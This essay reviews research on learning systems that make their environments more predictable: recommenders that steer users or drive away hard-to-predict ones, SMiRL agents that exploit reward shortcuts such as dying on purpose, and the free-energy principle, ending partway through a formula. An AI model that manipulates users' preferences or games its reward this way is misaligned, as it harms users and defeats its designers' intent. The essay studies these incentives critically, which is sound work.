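# Do learning systems make their environments more predictable?

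## What it means to make an environment more predictable

A predictor is a program that assigns probabilities to future events. Training adjusts the program so that those probabilities fit what then happens. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products a person is shown, usually contain a click predictor that estimates how likely a given user is to click on a given item. A deployed recommender affects what its users do next by deciding what they see. The click predictor's score can therefore rise because the users have changed, as well as because it models them more accurately. The textbook account includes only the second possibility because it treats users as unaffected by the system.

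*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. It can make its users easier to predict as a group without changing any individual, by driving away the people it predicts badly. Suppose a service has 100 equally active users, and its model predicts 60 of them correctly 90 percent of the time and the other 40 only half the time. Overall accuracy is 74 percent. If 30 of those 40 leave the service, accuracy rises to about 84 percent, even though the model has not improved and the remaining users behave as they did before.

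In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the two ways to lower prediction error learning and steering. Learning means fitting the data as they are. Steering means changing the people or the world that the model predicts, and the term doesn't imply that the software intends to do so. They write that until recently, machine learning researchers had studied only learning.

### Surprisal, entropy and predictability

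To tell whether a system is learning about people or steering them, we need a measure of how hard people are to predict that does not depend on how good the current model is. Information theory supplies most of this measure. The surprisal of an outcome is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and one the model treated as certain has 0 bits. Surprisal therefore depends on the model as well as the outcome. Entropy is the average surprisal when the model's probabilities are the true ones, and it measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it.

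If a person picks one of four items each day, independently of previous days, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the surprisals under a correct model are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Their average, weighted by probability, is the entropy, 1.75 bits. An untrained predictor that gives each item a probability of 1/4 averages 2 bits. Training can remove the extra 0.25 bits, but it can't bring the average below 1.75.

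If the person's habits change so that they pick the first item 90 percent of the time and the other three equally often otherwise, the entropy drops to 0.63 bits. Even without retraining, the old model now averages 1.17 bits instead of 1.75, and retraining brings it down to 0.63. The change in the person's habits improved the score more than four times as much as learning everything about their earlier habits could.

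Predictability is how low the best available predictor's error can go on a given source of data. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of the field, define it for sequences of discrete choices as the accuracy of an ideal algorithm that has the whole history and always names the most probable next state. For the person above that is 50 percent before the change and 90 percent after it. Researchers seldom know the true probabilities, so they estimate a ceiling from the entropy instead. If a sequence has entropy S and C possible states, the ceiling Π is the solution of

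S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(C − 1).

Xu and colleagues credit the method to Song and colleagues, who applied it to mobile-phone records and found that the predictability of people's movements between cell towers could be as high as 93 percent.

The formula treats all states except the most likely one as equally probable, so its ceiling on accuracy is too high when they are not. For the original habits it gives 53 percent, close to the true 50. Suppose the person drops the two rarest items and chooses between the other two with equal probability. Entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 1, and with C still at four the formula allows 81 percent accuracy, but the best possible guess is still right only half the time. The change would considerably improve a system's score on surprisal but not on its top guess, so whether the person has become "more predictable" depends on which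 score is used.

### Shifts that a learner causes itself

Machine-learning researchers call any change over time in the data a model receives "distributional shift". Krueger and colleagues coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift", or auto-induced shift, for the part that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. They contrast this with a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy, where the weather causes the shift.

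Auto-induced shift is not bad in itself. A collision-warning system is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the system's own data. Shift can also make prediction harder. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a traffic service forecasts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the forecast fails. Steering includes only shifts that reduce the predictor's error.

The shift takes two forms. One is a change in who is present, which statisticians call covariate shift. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and Krueger and colleagues point out that this self-selection can look like an improvement in a recommender's performance. The other is a change in how a given person behaves, called concept shift. They cite experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in which seeing a fake news story once made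 people rate it as more accurate afterwards. Krueger and colleagues infer that interest in such stories "presumably" rises too, though people may believe a headline without wanting more like it.

The two forms look the same in averages over all users. If a platform's audience is more partisan this year than last, the moderates may have left or changed their minds. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out which.

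Even a real change in someone's behaviour may not be a preference shift, meaning a change in what the person wants. Someone whose front page fills up with cookery videos will click on cookery videos because those are what they are shown. Someone who finds a good new channel will probably watch the next episode, which makes them easier to predict in that respect, but they may only have found a better way to satisfy a taste they already had.

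### Three causes

The same narrowing of behaviour can come about in quite different ways.

Designers reward some agents for low surprisal, that is, for making observations to which the agent's own model gives high probability. Such an agent can earn its reward by learning how its surroundings work, by moving somewhere quiet, or by changing its surroundings so that less happens in them. An agent that makes its environment more predictable is then working as specified.

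More often, nobody asked for steering, but it happens to raise the score. The designers of a news recommender want accurate predictions about their readers as they are, but the accuracy score also rises if the recommender makes readers easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues class this as a specification problem, because the metric specifies the goal but not how to reach it. Whether a learner exploits this gap depends on how it is trained. A myopic learner is trained only on its immediate score, with no credit for later effects of its actions. It should have no incentive to steer, because changing people improves only later predictions. Krueger and colleagues experiment with training methods that remove this protection.

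A company can also make people more predictable through the way it chooses between models. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) distinguish a firm that fits its model to historical data, and so can only learn from existing behaviour, from one that selects models by A/B testing, which means trying different versions on randomly chosen groups of users and keeping the one that does best. A/B testing measures each model on the behaviour that the model itself brings about, so the firm may end up keeping one that moves people towards more predictable habits, even if no engineer intended it. This can affect video makers as well as viewers. In one of their examples, a platform rewards video makers for consistency, which makes the size of their audience easier to forecast. How much a firm can gain this way depends on how far it can change people's behaviour, which competition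 and outside options limit in their theoretical model.

The remaining cause is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape behaviour and that behaviour becomes its next training data. A loop can narrow what people do without benefiting the learner. Suppose a fixed rule, with no score to improve, shows each person more of whatever they clicked on last. If people tend to click on what is at the top of the page, an accidental first click on a boxing video brings more boxing videos, which get more clicks, and after a month the person's record looks like a boxing fan's. In a system that does have a score, the narrowing may raise it as a by-product, but the loop would run even if it did not.

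Click logs look much the same in all three cases, and a real platform may combine them. The difference matters most when someone tries to intervene. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may still change people's preferences incidentally after its incentive to do so is removed. A fix for the second cause can therefore leave the third in place.

### Predictable is not the same as alike

Complaints about recommender systems often run two outcomes together: each person becoming easier to predict, and different people becoming more alike. The second is homogenization. An identity from information theory separates them:

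H(item) = H(item given user) + I(item; user).

H(item) is the entropy of the next choice on the platform when we do not know who is choosing. H(item given user) is the average entropy that remains when we do know. The last term, the mutual information, is the difference between the two, and it measures how much we learn about the choice from knowing the user. It is zero when everyone chooses with the same probabilities, and it grows as people's habits diverge.

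Two equally active users and four items are enough to show how the terms move.

| What the two users choose | H(item) | H(item given user) | I(item; user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose uniformly among all four items | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Each settles on a different item | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both settle on the same item | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One alternates at random between items 1 and 2, the other between items 3 and 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
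| Both alternate at random between items 1 and 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Individual predictability does not measure homogenization. Suppose two users start out choosing uniformly at random, and each then settles on a single item. Both are now perfectly predictable, whichever items they settled on. They are identical if they settled on the same item, but less alike than they were at the start if they settled on different ones.

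The last two rows of the table show the reverse. When the users go from separate pairs of items to a shared pair, each is as hard to predict as before, but they no longer differ from each other. Total variety can also mislead. When the users go from choosing uniformly among all the items to choosing from separate pairs, each user's range halves, but the platform as a whole still has 2 bits of entropy. An auditor who looked only at the overall popularity of items would miss the change.

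A third quantity, concentration, is the degree to which total consumption falls on a few items. It tracks the left-hand side of the identity. Concentration increases when each user settles on a different item, because two of the four items then have no audience, even though the users have become less alike.

The identity also suggests which outcome a given system has reason to favour. A predictor without access to users' identities faces H(item), and can reach zero error only if everyone ends up choosing the same thing. A personalized predictor with plenty of data on each user faces H(item given user), which falls to zero whether or not the users resemble one another. For such a system, steering people towards individual ruts pays as well as steering them towards a common one. (With little data per person the balance tips somewhat towards sameness, because what the model learns from one user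 then carries over to the next.)

H(item given user) is an average over users, so it can change when someone leaves, even if nobody's habits change. If one user always picks item 1 and the other picks uniformly, it is 1 bit. If the second user leaves, it falls to zero.

### Russell's hypothesis

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a strong claim about steering in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for a general audience. He writes that the algorithms that select content on social media typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they present. He argues that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than simply to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and that it is hard to imagine a category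 of article that would reliably draw die-hard centrists. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

This is best read as a hypothesis with several parts, which could be true or false separately. Clicks and predictability are less closely linked than the wording suggests. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worthless to a system that maximizes clicks. The system benefits far more from a user who clicks on nearly everything, even if it is hard to guess what that user would choose from a menu. Predictability helps the system only where it makes it easier to find items that will get a click. In a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell moves between the two ideas, describing people who become more susceptible to clicking and people who become more predictable.

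The claim also depends on the algorithm. In an endnote to the book, Russell concedes that simple supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled past examples, may not have the effect unless a company combines it with A/B testing. If the system represents the user's state or history of interactions, he says, the effect "will" occur with reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to increase reward, and with bandit algorithms, which try out options and shift towards those that do well. That seems too strong. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner that could discover an incentive to change people may still not act on it, because working out which recommendations will change them is too difficult or because ordinary gains in accuracy are larger.

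Russell offers little evidence for the premise about extreme views. In his statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he attributes it to "common sense". The premise may be right, but entropy depends on how narrow someone's choices are, not on where they lie politically, so a reader who opens only football reports can be as predictable as someone with extreme political views.

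Russell's confidence about the real-world effect has varied too. In the book he states it as fact, whereas his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. In the podcast he calls the available data suggestive but not conclusive, and says that the social media companies have the facts. In his Senate testimony he bases the claim of manipulation on theoretical analysis and simulations, and blames the companies' secrecy for the lack of large-scale experiments. Any such experiment would have to follow individuals and measure their preferences as well as their clicks, because a platform that lost its moderate users could end up with a more extreme and more predictable audience without changing anyone's preferences.

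## Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

The simplest reason for a system to make its world more predictable is that its designers reward it for doing so. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents this way in video games and robot simulations, using a method they called *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning). The idea came from the free-energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. The agents are rewarded only for reaching states that resemble the ones they have already been in, not for winning.

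### How SMiRL works

A state is the description of the world that the agent receives, such as a picture of a game board. An episode is one run of the game. At each step of an episode:

1. The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
2. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its density model gave to the new state. The density model is a probability distribution that the program has fitted to the states seen so far in the episode, so the reward is surprisal with the sign reversed.
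3. The program adds the new state to the record and refits the density.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for picking actions) between batches of episodes so that the agent collects more reward.

In Tetris, the density consists of 40 numbers, one for each cell of a 4-by-10 board. Each number is the share of past frames in which a block occupied that cell. If a cell has been empty 95 percent of the time, finding it empty again has a surprisal of 0.07 bits, and finding it full has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. The surprisal of the whole board is the sum over its cells. For the simulated robots, the density is a separate bell curve for each joint angle and velocity.

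Because the density keeps changing, the same state can earn different rewards at different points in an episode. This violates the Markov assumption of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which is that what happens next, including the reward, depends only on the current state and action. Berseth and colleagues restore the Markov property by giving the policy the density's parameters and the number of steps so far, along with the state. This also lets the policy account for how the states it visits will change the density.

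The reward limits the entropy of the states that the agent visits. Let d be the true distribution of states under the current policy and p the agent's density. Summed over the steps of an episode,

Σ H(sₜ) = −Σ E[log d(sₜ)] ≤ −Σ E[log p(sₜ)].

The left side is entropy, and the right side is the average surprisal that the agent is trying to reduce. Average surprisal exceeds entropy when the agent's probabilities are wrong, and a better-fitting density can remove the difference. To reduce average surprisal below the current entropy, the agent has to change d, by going somewhere else or by altering its surroundings.

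The bound covers only variation within an episode. Suppose a lamp stays on one of four colours, picked at random at the start of each episode. Its colour has an entropy of 2 bits across episodes, but within an episode it adds almost no surprise after the agent's first few looks.

The density also doesn't record the order in which states occur. A traffic light that alternates strictly between red and green is perfectly predictable, yet a SMiRL agent's surprise is 1 bit at every step, because each colour appears half the time. SMiRL therefore rewards familiarity, which is narrower than predictability. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) uses entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the current one is known, which is zero for the traffic light. It trains agents on a weighted mix of task reward and low entropy rate.

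### A shelter in bits

Berseth and colleagues illustrate their method with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. The unfamiliar shelter surprises the robot at first, but over a long stay the robot experiences less surprise in total than it would outside.

Suppose that four kinds of weather are equally likely at every step, and that the inside of the shelter always looks the same. The density is based on how often each of the five observations has occurred, with each count starting at one so that nothing has zero probability. The robot has spent 20 steps outside and seen each kind of weather five times. Each kind of weather now has a probability of 6/25, so the surprise of another step outside is 2.06 bits. The inside of the shelter has a probability of only 1/25, so the surprise of the first step indoors is 4.64 bits.

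| Steps since the choice | Cost of that step indoors | Total if indoors | Total if outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.64 bits | 4.6 bits | 2.1 bits |
| 8 | 2.00 bits | 23.3 bits | 17.1 bits |
| 20 | 1.14 bits | 40.7 bits | 42.2 bits |
| 80 | 0.38 bits | 77.6 bits | 165.3 bits |

The totals for staying outside assume that the weather remains evenly mixed. By the eighth step, the shelter is about as surprising per step as the weather, and by the twentieth, its lower surprise has made up for the initial excess. A myopic learner would never go in, because the first step indoors is more than twice as surprising as staying out. Entering early also lowers the total. A robot that entered at the first step of the episode would accumulate only 22 bits of surprise over 100 steps, because it would have no outdoor record for the new observations to outweigh.

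### What the agents learned

After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played Tetris almost perfectly. It had no deaths, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. The reward for avoiding surprise favours good play because new pieces keep arriving, and the agent has to clear rows to return to a board it has seen before.

The agents also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a treadmill carrying it backwards, and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. It fell less often in all three tasks.

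The clearest example of an agent accepting early surprise comes from a maze called HauntedHouse. Enemies chase the agent, which can escape to a safe room through doors whose positions change each episode. Searching for the doors raises surprisal at first, but the safe room then keeps it low for the rest of the episode. The SMiRL agent reached the room only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been.

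The researchers also had to block some easier ways of earning the reward. In the Doom scenarios, agents learned to die as soon as possible because that returned them to a familiar starting state, so the researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, quickly piling every piece into one tower also gave low entropy, so the researchers let the episode continue after a loss, clearing the board but keeping the accumulated record. The agents' competent play depended partly on these choices, since the same reward would have produced agents that lose on purpose under other rules about how episodes end.

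What counts as familiar also depends on the record. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris density from a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks into something like a checkerboard, making the game match expectations that the researchers had supplied.

Reinforcement learning can evidently discover long, coordinated sequences of actions that keep order, and these can look like skill at a task that nobody rewarded. But these agents were rewarded only for low surprisal, so we cannot tell from these results whether a system trained for something else, such as accurate prediction, would start making order as a side effect.

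### The opposite reward

Most earlier methods for training agents without an assigned task rewarded novelty. Berseth and colleagues ran two such methods, ICM and RND, in the same environments. In Tetris, these agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse as training went on. The robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines one common novelty reward as the surprisal of the new state given the previous state and action. SMiRL's reward has the opposite sign and is not conditioned on the previous state and action. The known weakness of the novelty reward is that an agent can do well by watching television static, which never becomes easier to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that such an agent will keep a random display running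 even when it already knows the odds and has nothing left to learn from it.

Another curiosity reward, learning progress, avoids this. It measures how much updating a model on an observation raises the probability the model gives to that observation. Pure noise earns no reward because updating on it does not help. Learning progress rewards improvement in the model, whereas a SMiRL agent can do well without understanding much about its world, as long as it ends up somewhere familiar.

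Rewards for novelty and for avoiding surprise can work together, because novelty methods compare a state with everything the agent has seen in training, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode. In HauntedHouse and on the treadmill, adding a novelty bonus helped the agent find better ways to keep surprise low.

### Stable and unstable worlds

In a world where nothing happens unless the agent acts, the easiest way to avoid surprise is to do nothing. Berseth and colleagues argue that their method, SMiRL, suits unstable environments, where disruptive events keep happening on their own. They propose a test for instability called the relative entropy gap. They estimate the entropy of the states visited by a SMiRL agent, a novelty-seeking agent (RND) and an agent that acts at random. They then subtract the random agent's entropy from each of the other two and add the results. A negative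 total suggests an unstable environment, where an agent encounters novelty without seeking it and has to act to reduce it.

| Environment | Novelty-seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

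Tetris and Berzerk fit the idea well. In Tetris, SMiRL reduces entropy well below the level of random play, while the novelty-seeker barely raises it. In Berzerk, the novelty-seeker raises entropy a good deal, while SMiRL barely reduces it.

However, the gap depends on how well the algorithms trained as well as on the environment. River Raid's gap is close to zero because both agents did the opposite of what they were rewarded for. The SMiRL agent ended up with more entropy than random play, and the novelty-seeker with less. Gravitar has a positive gap even though SMiRL greatly reduced entropy there. The size of the gap also depends on how each game represents its state, so −43.4 does not mean that DefendTheLine is four times as unstable as Tetris.

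*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) supports the general pattern. It compared other rewards of this type and found that agents seeking novelty or information did best in deterministic worlds, while agents seeking control over future states did better in random ones.

### Letting the agent choose

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that decides for itself whether to raise or lower surprise. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one of the two rewards. Its feedback afterwards is

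f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random),

where H is the entropy of the states visited by the end of the episode. The absolute value makes the two directions equal in principle. The bandit comes to favour whichever reward moves entropy further from what random behaviour would produce, on the reasoning that a large difference shows control.

In a static maze, the agent settled on raising surprise and found the exit, while an agent that always tried to lower it stood still. In Tetris, the agent settled on lowering surprise and learned to survive. In a game called Butterflies, the agent scores by catching randomly moving butterflies, which removes a source of randomness. On a large map, it chose to lower surprise and caught more than half of them. On a small map, where even random movement catches most of the butterflies, avoiding them could change entropy about as much as catching them, and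 the agent settled on avoiding them.

The bandit's feedback measures how much influence the agent has, but influence is not always useful. In simplified versions of the Atari games Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, agents trained on the game score ended up with about the same entropy as random ones, so neither raising nor lowering surprise was a good guide to playing well. In the image-based version of Freeway, an agent always rewarded for lowering surprise scored no points, while the adaptive agent did slightly better than one always rewarded for raising it.

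A more recent design, from Furutanpey and Dustdar's *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026), does without the switch. It rewards an agent for information about how its world works and subtracts a penalty for randomness that learning could not remove. The agent should explore while there is something to learn, then prefer actions with less random outcomes. In their tests, SMiRL almost never reached the exit of a small maze (its success rate peaked at 0.01). In small Butterflies, SMiRL caught 2.71 insects per episode, barely more than the 2.29 caught by a random walker.

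Their own agent caught 3.47, and its success rate in the maze peaked at 0.79. A simple novelty-seeker also did well in both games, with 3.26 catches and a perfect peak success rate in the maze, which weakens the case for the more elaborate reward. Furutanpey and Dustdar also report that their agent acted as a novelty-seeker in Butterflies, because its measure of novelty included the number of insects left. An agent that makes its environment more orderly may therefore be seeking novelty, and one cannot tell from its behaviour alone which reward it was trained on.

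SMiRL has also done poorly at making agents cautious. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared real mice with simulated ones in an arena patrolled by a robot predator. The real mice paused near the entrance in about 28 percent of runs, while a standard reinforcement learning agent never did. Adding a SMiRL-style reward did not make the agent pause. Han and colleagues suggest that the reward penalizes all surprising changes alike, including a move from danger to safety.

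This is a weak test of the original method. It replaces the density over past states with the prediction error of a learned model, and the printed formula has the opposite sign to the penalty described.

### Finding calm and making it

An agent can earn a reward for avoiding surprise without making its environment more orderly. A robot that moves into a shelter escapes the weather but doesn't change it. A Tetris agent that clears rows earns the same kind of reward by making the board itself more orderly.

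Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, separated these outcomes in a small simulated world with two rooms. One room is empty, and the other contains moving particles that the agent can stop by tagging them. The agent sees only the area around it. They compared agents with three different rewards:

- An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations, which is SMiRL applied to what the agent can see, often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.
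- An agent rewarded for gaining information about the hidden state of the world found the particles and watched them, but did not stop them.
- An agent rewarded for keeping its beliefs about the whole world steady over time went looking for the particles and stopped them.

The last agent builds a model that includes things it cannot see. A particle out of view makes its beliefs uncertain, so hiding from it does not help. The same reward led agents to find and shoot monsters in a Doom scenario, and to find and immobilize a bouncing box in a 3D room. The reward works only if the model represents the moving objects, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate exploring agent to collect data for training the model.

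The choice of state representation therefore determines what counts as surprise and whether the agent withdraws or intervenes. The original SMiRL agents mostly saw their whole game, so they had little opportunity to look away. A recommender that drives away hard-to-predict users is closer to the agent that hides, because those users no longer count toward its score, just as the particles were no longer in the agent's view.

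Intervening can also be dangerous. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this reward might learn to trap or disable one another. Around living things, they warn, such an agent "may learn to trap or destroy them" unless cooperation seemed likely to leave less uncertainty.

Experiments with robot swarms come closest to the choice that a predictor of people faces. In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) gave each of 100 simulated robots two neural networks, one to choose actions and one to predict the next sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm selected pairs of networks for prediction accuracy alone. The robots mostly sense one another, so each is part of the others' environment.

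The swarms arranged themselves into lines, pairs, clusters and other patterns in which little changed. In the final generation, median accuracy ranged from 71 to 93 percent, depending on how crowded the grid was. When the researchers removed 12 robots from one line pattern, the remaining robots largely rebuilt it.

Accuracy could have risen because the predictors adapted to the behaviour or because the behaviour adapted to the predictors. Kaiser and Hamann say that it is generally hard to tell which happened. In one version of the experiment, however, only the behaviour could adapt, because they replaced the predictor with fixed predictions that described a line, with neighbours in front and behind and nobody to the sides. Every run of this version produced lines, compared with only about a quarter of the unrestricted runs on the larger of the two grids. A score for accurate prediction can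 thus shape behaviour even when the predictions never improve, although here the algorithm selected the behaviour directly for that score.

### When the environment is people's habits

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies SMiRL to office electricity use. The controller receives hourly prices from the utility and sets its own prices for office workers, who move their consumption to cheaper hours. Each time step is a day. The main reward is for lowering the building's energy costs. A second term, with an adjustable weight, rewards low surprisal in the workers' hourly consumption.

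Arnold and colleagues say this amounts to minimizing how much people's energy use changes from day to day. This is steering in the sense used here, and they present it as a benefit because workers would adjust their habits within a stable system instead of struggling to understand an unstable one.

The tests used only simulated workers. With the extra term weighted at 0.12, the controller reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the term, and the final reward was the same. Consumption also varied less throughout. At weights of 0.25 and above, the controller did worse than the ordinary version, perhaps because it explored too little. At 0.01, the term made no real difference.

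Arnold and colleagues attribute the faster learning to regularities in how people use energy. A simpler explanation for the steadier consumption may be that the simulated workers were responding to the controller's prices, which varied less from day to day.

The workers' new habits were regular but not good for the grid. They learned to use large amounts of power just before the expensive hours began, which would create a new peak if many buildings did the same. Neither reward term penalized this, because the building's bill was low and the same spike came back every day.

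## The free-energy principle and the dark-room problem

Berseth and colleagues took the idea for their reward from the free-energy principle, developed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. He argues that organisms persist by avoiding surprise. For example, being on land is improbable for a fish, and a fish that stays there dies. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains that an organism must keep its body within certain limits to stay alive, so it must avoid events that would be unusual in the environment it is suited to.

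An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to add up the probability of its current sensations over every possible state of the world. Friston's free-energy principle is that organisms instead minimize variational free energy, which is never lower than surprise and depends only on the organism's sensations and its model of the world.

### How free energy works

Let x be the hidden state of the world and o what the organism observes. The organism has a model p(o, x), which gives the probability of each combination, and a current belief q(x) about the hidden state. Variational free energy is

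F = E[log q(x) − log p(o, x)],

where the average is over q. Since p(o, x) = p(x | o) p(o), the expression splits in two:

F = E[log q(x) − log p(x | o)] − log p(o).

The last part is the surprisal of the observation. The rest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the organism's belief and the true posterior, p(x | o), the belief Bayes' rule would give for the same model and observation. This divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is an upper bound on surprisal.

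Suppose a lizard is either in the sun or in the shade. Its model gives an 80 percent chance of being in the sun, a 90 percent chance of feeling warm there, and an 80 percent chance of feeling cold in the shade. The lizard feels cold. Under its model, feeling cold has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, so its surprisal is 2.06 bits.

| Situation | Belief that it is in the sun | Divergence | Surprisal | Free energy |
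|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels cold, belief not yet updated | 80% | 0.66 bits | 2.06 bits | 2.72 bits |
| Feels cold, belief updated | 33% | 0 bits | 2.06 bits | 2.06 bits |
| Has moved, feels warm, belief updated | 95% | 0 bits | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |

Perception changes the lizard's belief and removes the 0.66 bits of divergence, but the lizard is still cold, and cold is still improbable under its model. To reduce the other 2.06 bits, the lizard has to change what it feels, by moving into the sun. Friston's term for using action as well as perception to reduce free energy is active inference.

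The lizard could also lower its surprisal by changing its model. If a long spell in the shade reduced its prior for sun from 80 percent to 20 percent, feeling cold would have a surprisal of 0.60 bits and feeling warm would have 1.56 bits. The lizard would then have a reason to stay in the shade. Much of the dispute about the free-energy principle concerns where the prior comes from and what can change it.

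### The dark room

If organisms minimize surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Yet animals play, explore and go out to look for food. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces the idea to a 1992 remark by David Mumford, who compared the brain's pursuit of perfect prediction to Nirvana but did not mean this as an objection.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the problem in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation. Friston answers that surprise exists only relative to a model. He distinguishes H(s), the entropy of the sensations, from H(s | m), their average surprisal under the creature's model m. A dark room lowers H(s), but it lowers H(s | m) only for a creature whose model makes darkness probable, such as an animal that evolved in caves. People's models make food, light and movement probable,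 so a long stay in the room would surprise them.

The lizard example shows how much the entropy of sensations can differ from their average surprise under a model. Suppose the shade is a burrow that always feels cold, and a rock outside feels warm nine times out of ten. The burrow's sensations have zero entropy, and the rock's have 0.47 bits. Under the lizard's original model, its surprise is 2.06 bits at every step in the burrow but averages 0.56 bits on the rock, so it reduces its surprise by moving to the rock, even though the rock is less predictable.

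Thornton objects that this answer allows too much, because almost any behaviour can count as minimizing surprise if we are free to choose the model. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities to pixels in different ways. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second does nothing. The third wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, and the fourth recognizes a pink elephant and flees.

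Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy, and that each environment has one best model. Clark doubts that there is one best model, because many species share a wood, each adapted to it in its own way, and it is unclear what would make one of them optimal.

### Whether the prior contains desires

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, raise the same worry about predictive processing, a family of theories on which the mind's basic aim is to minimize prediction error. Hunger is easy to predict, as Klein points out in a passage they quote: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." If prediction error is all that matters, someone who correctly predicts starving to death in the room has no reason to leave it.

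Defenders can say that people have a built-in prediction that they will be fed, so hunger is surprising however regularly it grows. Sun and Firestone think this reply is either false or trivial. People may not make such predictions about themselves. And if defenders can add a prediction whenever they need one, the theory fits any behavior. Defenders could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticized as empty.

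Another problem is explaining when a prediction should change. The prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" can make someone get up and drink only if it withstands the evidence that they are not drinking. Otherwise they could remove the error by changing the prediction. Yet people do revise it when they learn that the water is unsafe or when they are fasting.

*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) responds to the dark-room problem by arguing that predictions differ in confidence, or precision. Precise predictions lead to action, while imprecise ones are revised to fit the evidence. Some predictions, such as that of adequate blood sugar, are precise from birth. Others become precise through repetition, as in habits, or through learning from other people. In a hunger striker, a social or political expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily one. Van de Cruys and colleagues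 say the theory is testable because, once we specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone reply that people would still want to leave a dark room even if it had an intravenous drip and a thermostat to meet every bodily need. If the prior also includes friends and hikes, it contains the desires that the theory was meant to replace. Sun and Firestone also describe someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight and asks friends to stop them. According to the theory, a confident prediction should help bring about the drinking.

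Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, offer what seems to me the clearest way to sort this out.

Junker and colleagues point out that recent active-inference models store an agent's beliefs about its surroundings in one table and the outcomes it prefers in another. An agent that prefers red can learn that its whole world is blue and still prefer red. They conclude that these preferences work as desires, even if the mathematics writes them as probabilities. If so, the agent leaves the dark room because of preferences that its designer or evolutionary history put into the prior, and minimizing surprise does not supply those preferences.

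### A value for information

The other main reply is that leaving the room teaches an agent something. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent has to minimize surprise over the long run, so it should accept some now in order to learn how to avoid more later. They formalize this with expected free energy, which scores a plan π by the observations it is likely to produce:

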